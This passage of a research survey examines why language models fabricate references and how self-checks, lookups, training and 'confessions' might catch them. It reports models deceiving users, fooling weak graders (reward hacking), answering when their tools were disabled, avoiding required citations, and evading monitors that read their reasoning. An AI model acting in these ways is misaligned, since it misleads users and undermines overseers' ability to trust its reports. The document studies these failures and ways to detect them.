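For references, V could be the real titles on a topic and E the equally plausible invented ones. The judge accepts a title if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. The last term, δ, is the difference between the share of the model's output above this threshold and the share of the training text above it.

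The proof is short enough to follow in words:

1. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts a fraction f of the invented titles. Each of them has a probability above 1/|E|, so together they make up at least a fraction f of what the model writes.
2. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects a fraction r of the valid text. Then about the same fraction of the model's output, give or take δ, also lies below the threshold. Valid titles can account for at most |V|/|E| of that output, because there are only |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest must be invented.
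3. The model's error rate is therefore at least f + r − |V|/|E| − δ. The judging test is half valid text and half invented titles, so the judging error rate is the average of f and r, which gives the factor of 2.

If a topic has 100 real books and 10,000 plausible titles that don't exist, |V|/|E| is 0.01. If the judge is wrong 15% of the time and δ is 0.04, the error rate is at least 0.30 − 0.01 − 0.04 = 0.25, so at least a quarter of the titles the model writes will be invented.

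However, a model that judges titles well may still write many invented ones. Suppose the model gives ten of the invented titles a probability of 5% each and divides the other 50% equally among the 100 real books. Half of the titles it writes are then invented. The threshold is 0.01%, so the judge accepts all the real books, wrongly accepts those ten inventions and rejects the other 9,990. It is wrong on 0.05% of the test, and δ is zero. The inequality then gives a minimum below zero, which rules nothing out.

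This can happen because the test draws invented titles at random, so it almost never includes the ten that the model writes. A self-check has to catch those ten, and the judge in this example would accept them all. The judge is therefore not a useful self-check, even though it is right 99.95% of the time in the theorem's sense.

Using the judge is also quite different from asking the model whether a title exists. A model could give an invented title a high probability and still answer "no" when asked about it, as GPT-4 did with its false factors. The theorem neither predicts this nor rules it out, so it can't settle whether Agrawal and colleagues were right about generation.

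It does suggest why errors remain after the first stage of training, which rewards a model for fitting its training text. If δ were large, raising or lowering the probabilities of all the statements above the threshold by the same factor would improve the fit, so training tends to make δ small. When δ is small, a model that can't tell real titles from invented ones has to write some invented ones.

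Kalai and colleagues stress that such errors are inevitable only for base models, which have had no further training. A system that answered a fixed set of questions from a database and said "I don't know" to everything else would make no errors, but it would fit ordinary text badly. Kalai co-wrote both papers, and the later one blames training more than the 2023 paper did.

### Grading that rewards guesses

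Developers train models further after the first stage, partly to reduce such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that the errors persist because of how the field grades models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a 5% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.05 points on average and saying "I don't know" earns none. Kalai and colleagues prove that under this kind of grading, declining to answer is never the best choice, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

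"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used tests and found that nine give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give some, though possibly less than for an answer rated fair that contains made-up information. If a correct answer earned one point, "I don't know" earned zero and a wrong answer lost nine, guessing would raise a model's expected score only when it was more than 90% sure. The paper recommends that existing tests state such penalties in their instructions.

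None of the ten is a test of references, so any effect on bibliographies would have to come from a general habit of guessing. But the incentive to guess may be even stronger for references. A grader who doesn't look them up may give an invented one full marks, and Kalai and colleagues note that language models used as graders sometimes accept wrong answers. In its system card for GPT-5 (2025), a report on the model's safety tests, OpenAI describes a similar problem in its own training. Reinforcement learning rewards successful outputs, so a model may learn to be overconfident or to trick a fallible grader even if its own reasoning shows uncertainty.

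The argument explains why errors persist after later training better than why they arise. Chen and colleagues tested two versions of the same Qwen3 model, one taken after the first stage of training and one trained further to follow instructions. The further-trained version got 1.9 percentage points fewer titles right in lists of five and 1.9 points more in lists of fifteen. Later training evidently didn't create the problem in this model, and it did almost nothing to solve it.

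How readily a model guesses can also change between versions. Anthropic reported in 2026 that when both models had to answer from memory, Claude Mythos 5.1 declined fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Mythos 5.1's net accuracy score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error. A test that counted only right answers would have ranked it above Mythos 5, which is the incentive that Kalai and colleagues describe.

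### What a model's written reasoning can show

If a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, contained a statement that the next reference was made up, that would look like direct evidence that the model could tell and wrote the reference anyway.

For the GPT-5 system card, OpenAI searched for more general admissions by having an automated monitor read the reasoning in a large set of conversations representative of real use. The monitor flagged responses as deceptive, which OpenAI defines as misrepresenting the model's reasoning or the actions it took. It flagged about 4.8% of responses from o3, an earlier reasoning model, and about 2.1% from GPT-5's reasoning version.

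These figures combine many kinds of deception, some of them minor, so they don't measure how often models knowingly invent references. On a separate set of test conversations, 81% of the monitor's flags were right, and it caught 84% of the deceptive responses. If deception is rarer in real use, a smaller share of the flags will be right, just as a reference check raises mostly false alarms when fabrications are rare.

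A more controlled test in the same system card more closely resembles a model being asked for references it can't look up. OpenAI gave models questions that required tools such as a web browser, then disabled the tools or made them return errors. It classified 61% of o3's responses as deceptive, compared with 11% for GPT-5's reasoning version. When OpenAI asked about images it had removed, the figures were 87% and 9%.

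In these tests, the model can detect the problem without remembering any literature, because the error message or missing image is part of the conversation. Yet o3 often answered anyway, which suggests that having the relevant information isn't enough to stop a model from making something up. GPT-5 did better after training that rewarded admitting failure.

A model that is required to give sources can also avoid citing anything instead of inventing a reference. GPT-5's reasoning version did worse than o3 in one category of deception, in which it sometimes decided not to cite anything although its instructions required it to. In many of those cases, there were no relevant sources to cite. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) tracks another behaviour, "Uses Calculator Tool to Avoid Citations", which the company first found in GPT-5.1.

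Reasoning text is an imperfect record of what influenced an answer. Mehta (2025), in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*, found that models systematically leave influences out of their reasoning, so a model whose reasoning shows no doubt about a reference may still have had a signal that the reference was invented. Reasoning can also include made-up content, as OpenAI warns about its own models in the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

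Some newer models may also be better at controlling what they write in their reasoning. In March 2026, GPT-5.4 followed instructions about the form of its reasoning in only 0.3% of cases where the reasoning was 10,000 characters long, which OpenAI took as a sign that the model would struggle to hide its thinking. But OpenAI's later safety overview for GPT-6 Astra reports that models of this class could evade monitors that read their reasoning, mainly in tests where they were told to. Anthropic likewise rated Mythos 5.1 as one of the best models it had tested at controlling its written reasoning.

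An admission can be sincere, in a sense, and still carry little information about whether a particular reference is fabricated. Suppose a model without web access lists five books, four real and one invented. It might write "I can't verify this, so I'll give a plausible title" before every one, having learned from its training data that language models invent references. This would describe its situation fairly, but it wouldn't distinguish the invented book from the real ones. Researchers could test for this by labelling references as real or fabricated and counting the admissions before each kind. If admissions were no more common before fabricated references than before real ones, they would show only that the model had learned a general caution about references.

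## Getting a model to omit or admit a fabricated reference

A model that attaches the same warning to every reference leaves the user to work out which ones to discard. Getting it to omit or flag only the fabricated ones is harder. Changing the prompt takes almost no effort, and retraining the model takes the most.

### Permission to be uncertain

Kim and colleagues changed the prompt for models that were checking references for HALLMARK. The usual prompt already allowed the verdict "uncertain", but the models rarely used it. The researchers added a reminder that the model's training data has a cutoff, and an instruction to answer "uncertain" if the reference might be newer than the cutoff or if the model couldn't confidently recall the paper.

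They tested the reminder on HALLMARK's set of 448 newer references and on 150 older ones, half of them faulty. The table's last two columns cover only the real papers on which the model gave a verdict.

| Model | "Uncertain" on newer references | "Uncertain" on older references | Newer real papers flagged, no reminder | Newer real papers flagged, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 48.9% | 8.7% | 18.6% | 9.7% |
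| GPT-5.1 | 94.4% | 52.7% | 75.9% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 95.3% | 80.9% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.2% | 0.7% | 59.5% | 47.0% |

The two zeros mean very little because, with the reminder, Qwen judged only one of the 448 newer references and GPT-5.1 judged about 25. Qwen also declined to judge nearly all the older references, so its answer hardly depended on which reference it saw. Gemini mostly responded as it had without the reminder.

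Only Claude Sonnet was often uncertain about newer references and rarely about older ones, so Kim and colleagues call its doubt selective. It also flagged a smaller share of the real papers it still judged as fabricated. That share should have stayed near 18.6% if the model had declined at random, so either it tended to decline the papers it would have got wrong, or the new wording also made it less likely to flag any reference.

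"Blanket abstention" doesn't fully describe GPT-5.1's behavior. It was uncertain about newer references 42 percentage points more often than about older ones, close to Claude Sonnet's difference of 40 points. GPT-5.1 may have a similar signal but apply a much stricter standard. Some of its uncertainty about older references may have been justified, since half of them were faulty and it had been reminded to decline any it couldn't recall. Still, it gave no verdict on half the references from years well covered by its training data, which makes the check of little use.

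Claude Sonnet's result could also have a simpler explanation. References usually give a year, and a model can decline those dated 2024 or later without remembering anything about the papers. Researchers could test this by comparing references from the same year and checking whether the model is uncertain mainly about those it can't recall. If so, the result would be good evidence of latent knowledge, because the reminder contains no information about any particular paper.

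### Looking up the doubtful references

Software can also filter references using a model's self-check, even if the model's answer includes no warning. It can drop the references that fail, although about 11% of the GPT-4 titles that passed Agrawal and colleagues' indirect query would still be fabricated. Looking up the failed references instead would avoid discarding real ones.

*Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (Wang, Khalid et al., 2026) uses two scores to decide how thoroughly to search for evidence about a claim. Certainty is essentially the gap between the model's probabilities for the verdicts "true" and "false". For consistency, the model writes several explanations assuming that the claim is true and several assuming that it is false. A separate model estimates how strongly the two sets contradict each other, and consistency is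 one minus the average estimate. For example, if the claim is that Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model that has learned the correct answer will mention Canberra even when told to assume the claim is true, so its explanations agree.

| Certainty | Consistency | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| High | High | Accepts the model's verdict without a search |
| High | Low | Searches for the point on which the explanations conflict |
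| Low | High | Has the model identify what it is missing, then searches for that |
| Low | Low | Searches repeatedly and reviews the evidence after each round |

The combined score was better calibrated than stated confidence. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on scientific claims, for example, its calibration error was 0.129, compared with 0.235 for stated confidence. The whole system usually judged claims more accurately than earlier fact-checkers, though with the small Mistral 7B it was worse at identifying false scientific claims.

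Wang and colleagues tested general claims, not references. For a reference, the claim could be "this paper exists". The search could miss an invented title that the model strongly associates with real authors, such as GPT-4's variant of Hillier and Lieberman's textbook, because that title could score high on both measures.

*Beyond Self-Knowledge* (2026) describes a simpler rule, searching whenever the model's stated confidence is below a threshold. Its test includes a control that makes the same number of searches on randomly chosen questions. A similar test for references would need this control, because looking up more references will catch more fabrications even if the model's confidence is meaningless.

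For most bibliographies, though, looking up every reference makes more sense than asking the model to check itself. A lookup works better wherever a catalogue covers the literature, and searching also cost Agrawal and colleagues less.

HALLMARK supports this, provided that the software handles failed lookups sensibly. Kim and colleagues wrote a lookup program that sorts references into verified, faulty and uncertain, and passed only the uncertain ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could make further lookups. Together, they caught 99.0% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of the valid ones. These figures count any reference left unresolved as faulty. Claude Sonnet alone, working from memory, caught 91.6% and wrongly flagged 16.1%. The researchers developed the program alongside the test set, so they treat its results as an upper limit.

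Treating one failed lookup as proof of fabrication causes false alarms, so Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a paper only if all the databases lack it or if its details conflict with a record. If just one database lacks it, a person should check.

Self-checks remain useful for works that no catalogue covers and for new preprints, which can take weeks or months to reach some databases. Even a perfect lookup does not test whether the model could have recognized the fabrication itself.

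### Training a model to question its answers

Altinisik, Fatehkia and colleagues (2026), in *Do I Really Know?*, trained models to check an answer before giving it. They started with the 87,622 training questions in TriviaQA, a collection of trivia questions with known answers, and produced a worked example from each:

1. The model answers the question.
2. A larger model writes a checking question that approaches the same fact differently, for example by rephrasing the original.
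3. The model answers the checking question without seeing its first answer.
4. The model answers the original question again, now with the checking question and its answer in view.
5. The larger model judges whether the two answers to the original question agree. If they do, the example ends with the answer. If they don't, it ends with the model declining to answer.

The researchers kept an example only if a correct first answer led to agreement or a wrong one led to disagreement. They then trained the model to write the whole sequence by itself, including the checking question.

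Many of these examples contain wrong answers, and ordinary training would teach the model to repeat them. So the researchers left the wrong answers in the text for the model to read but did not train it to write them. Without this step, most of the models withheld more of the answers they had previously got right.

The table gives results for the four larger models, as percentages of all the test questions:

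| Model | Wrong answers, before and after | Correct answers, before and after | Previously correct, now withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.8 → 10.1 | 79.9 → 75.0 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.0 → 9.7 | 77.0 → 74.3 | 4.8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 23.1 → 8.8 | 76.8 → 72.0 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 32.2 → 9.8 | 67.1 → 60.9 | 7.6 |

In all eight models tested, which had 2 to 12 billion parameters, the number of wrong answers fell by 32% to 70%. The share of questions answered correctly fell by 1.2 to 6.2 percentage points. This drop understates how many correct answers the models withheld, because they also got some questions right that they had missed before.

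A cruder method is to train a model to decline every question it previously got wrong. This reduced Gemma 2 9B's wrong answers further, to 6.9%, but also made it withhold 13.4% of answers, all of which it had previously got right.

The benefit was smaller on other question sets. On HotpotQA, the share of Gemma 2 9B's answers that were correct rose from 44.2% to 56.0%, and the model withheld about a fifth of the answers it had previously got right. So a model trained this way on trivia might still invent many references. A natural checking question for a book title would be "Who wrote it?", so the model would in effect run the indirect query on itself. Altinisik and colleagues tested only short factual questions, so it is not known whether this would work for references.

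### Revealing knowledge or creating a skill

If a model leaves out most of its invented references after such training, it may have learned to use a signal it already had. It may instead have learned from the training examples that recent papers with generic titles are often fabricated, much as Naser's text-only classifier did. The user benefits either way, but in the second case the result would not show that the model could have recognized its inventions before the training.

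A comparison by Altinisik and colleagues suggests that their training mostly drew on information the model already had. They compared training with self-consistency, in which the untrained model answers a question several times and declines if the answers disagree. Gemma 2 9B gave 74.0% correct and 11.3% wrong answers with self-consistency, and 74.3% and 9.7% after training. Repeating a question adds no knowledge, so the untrained model must already have had most of the information it needed to decline. The evidence from Gemma 3 12B is less clear, because it gave 8.8% wrong answers after training and 13.7% with self-consistency, for about the same share of correct ones.

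The other result comes from training a model on worked examples from a different model. Gemma 2 9B declined about 16% of the questions after training on its own examples, but only 1.5% after training on examples from Qwen2.5 7B. Ashuach and colleagues found that the same questions tend to be hard for different models, so Qwen's examples should have worked nearly as well if the training mainly taught which kinds of question are hard. Examples from the smaller Gemma 2 2B did work. Altinisik and colleagues suspect that each family of models represents uncertainty in its own way.

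They also argue that a model has to learn this kind of reasoning in training, because disrupting an untrained model's prompt with an unrelated question and answer made it withhold many correct answers. But the same experiment suggests that the untrained model had a useful signal, since 92.1% of the answers Gemma 2 9B still gave were right, up from 77.8% without the disruption. The experiment didn't test whether prompting the untrained model to go through the same checking steps would have worked.

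For references, researchers could save a copy of the model from before the training and probe its hidden states on the same titles. If the trained model declined the titles that the probe had classified as fabricated in the old copy, even among titles with similar wording, the training probably revealed a signal that the model already had. If the old copy had no such signal, the training more likely created the ability to recognize fabricated titles.

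### Rewarding a model for admitting its failures

A model can also give its usual answer and report any problems with it afterwards. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a version of GPT-5 Thinking trained to do this. After the model answers, a system message prompts it to write a "confession". The model lists the instructions and goals its answer should have met, assesses whether it met each one, and notes anything it was unsure about.

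During training, a separate grader scores the confession only for honesty and completeness. This score does not affect the reward for the main answer, so the model is not penalized for admitting a failure.

In one example, a user asked for a letter whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model labeled each sentence "(12)" or "(18)", sometimes wrongly, and admitted in its confession that it had not met the requirement. OpenAI had deliberately used a grader that was bad at counting. During training, the model got better at fooling this grader in its main answers, but its confessions became more accurate.

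*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains why a model might use a trick in a task and then admit it in a confession. If a real solution has a 10% chance of satisfying the grader and a trick has a 50% chance, the trick earns more reward on average. Denying the trick in the confession may also work half the time, but admitting it earns more because the model can point to evidence that even a weak grader can check.

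Across tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model failed to follow its instructions and then didn't confess in 4.4% of cases on average. *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, a summary of the research, gives separate results for five tests of hallucination:

| | Confessed | Did not confess |
|---|---|---|
| Made something up | 39.2% | 2.9% |
| Did not make anything up | 11% | 42.2% |

If we treat the confession as a self-check, its detection rate is about 93% and its false-positive rate about 21%. These figures are rough because the four shares add up to only 95.3%. They make the method look promising for references, but neither OpenAI's post nor the summary mentions references.

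Confessions about invented references may be harder to grade than confessions about word counts. A grader told that a sentence has the wrong number of words can count them, but it can't confirm that a title is invented without a catalogue. OpenAI considers it an advantage that the training doesn't need labels showing what the model really did wrong. For references, training without them could reward a model for expressing doubt about every title, or only about those a well-read grader would find odd. This is close to the problem Christiano and colleagues described, in which a system learns to report what a person would believe. Giving the grader a catalogue would largely solve it.

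The training seems to have built on an ability the model already had. Barak and colleagues compared confessions from before and after training. When the model had misbehaved, training made it more likely to admit this outright and less likely to write that it was unsure. When the model had not misbehaved, training made little difference, whereas a general tendency to confess more would also have increased false confessions. These results combine many kinds of misbehaviour, so they may not hold for invented facts in particular.

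Barak and colleagues also point out that a model writing a confession can draw on the internal computations behind its answer, which an outside judge can't see. They don't yet know whether this helps. They propose comparing a model's confessions about its own answers with its confessions about another model's answers. Doing this with references would directly test privileged access.

Confessions don't prevent failures, so software would still have to remove the references that the model admitted to inventing. OpenAI found that when the model didn't confess a failure, the cause was nearly always genuine confusion, such as not realizing it had made a mistake. If this is also true of references, the number of fabrications that a well-trained model doesn't confess would roughly indicate how many it can't recognize.

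### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a company that evaluates AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it doesn't have the right answer:

guessing rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + partial answers + questions declined)

The company calls this the "hallucination rate". The questions test general facts in business, law, health, science and other fields, rather than references. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the original version, with 6,000 questions, it deducted points for wrong answers so that models would not gain by guessing. Kalai and colleagues recommend this change in grading.

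The rate varies widely among leading models. In November 2026, it was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). On the same version of the test, it was 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. The rate can also change quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy. The company later revised the test, so the 51% isn't comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 59%.

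A low rate doesn't by itself show that a model can tell what it knows, because a model that declined every question would score 0%. Gemini 4 Carbon did better than that, with a net score of 54. If this is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, it got about 59% of the questions right and 5% wrong, so about 93% of its full answers were correct. If it had declined questions at random, it would have got about 93% right had it answered them all, but no model on the list at the time scored above 68%. So it must have been declining mostly questions it would have got wrong.

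Gemini may have recognized either gaps in its own memory or questions that are hard for any model. Each test question also covers only one fact, and a model that declines to name the author of an obscure book could still invent one of the titles when a user asks for five.
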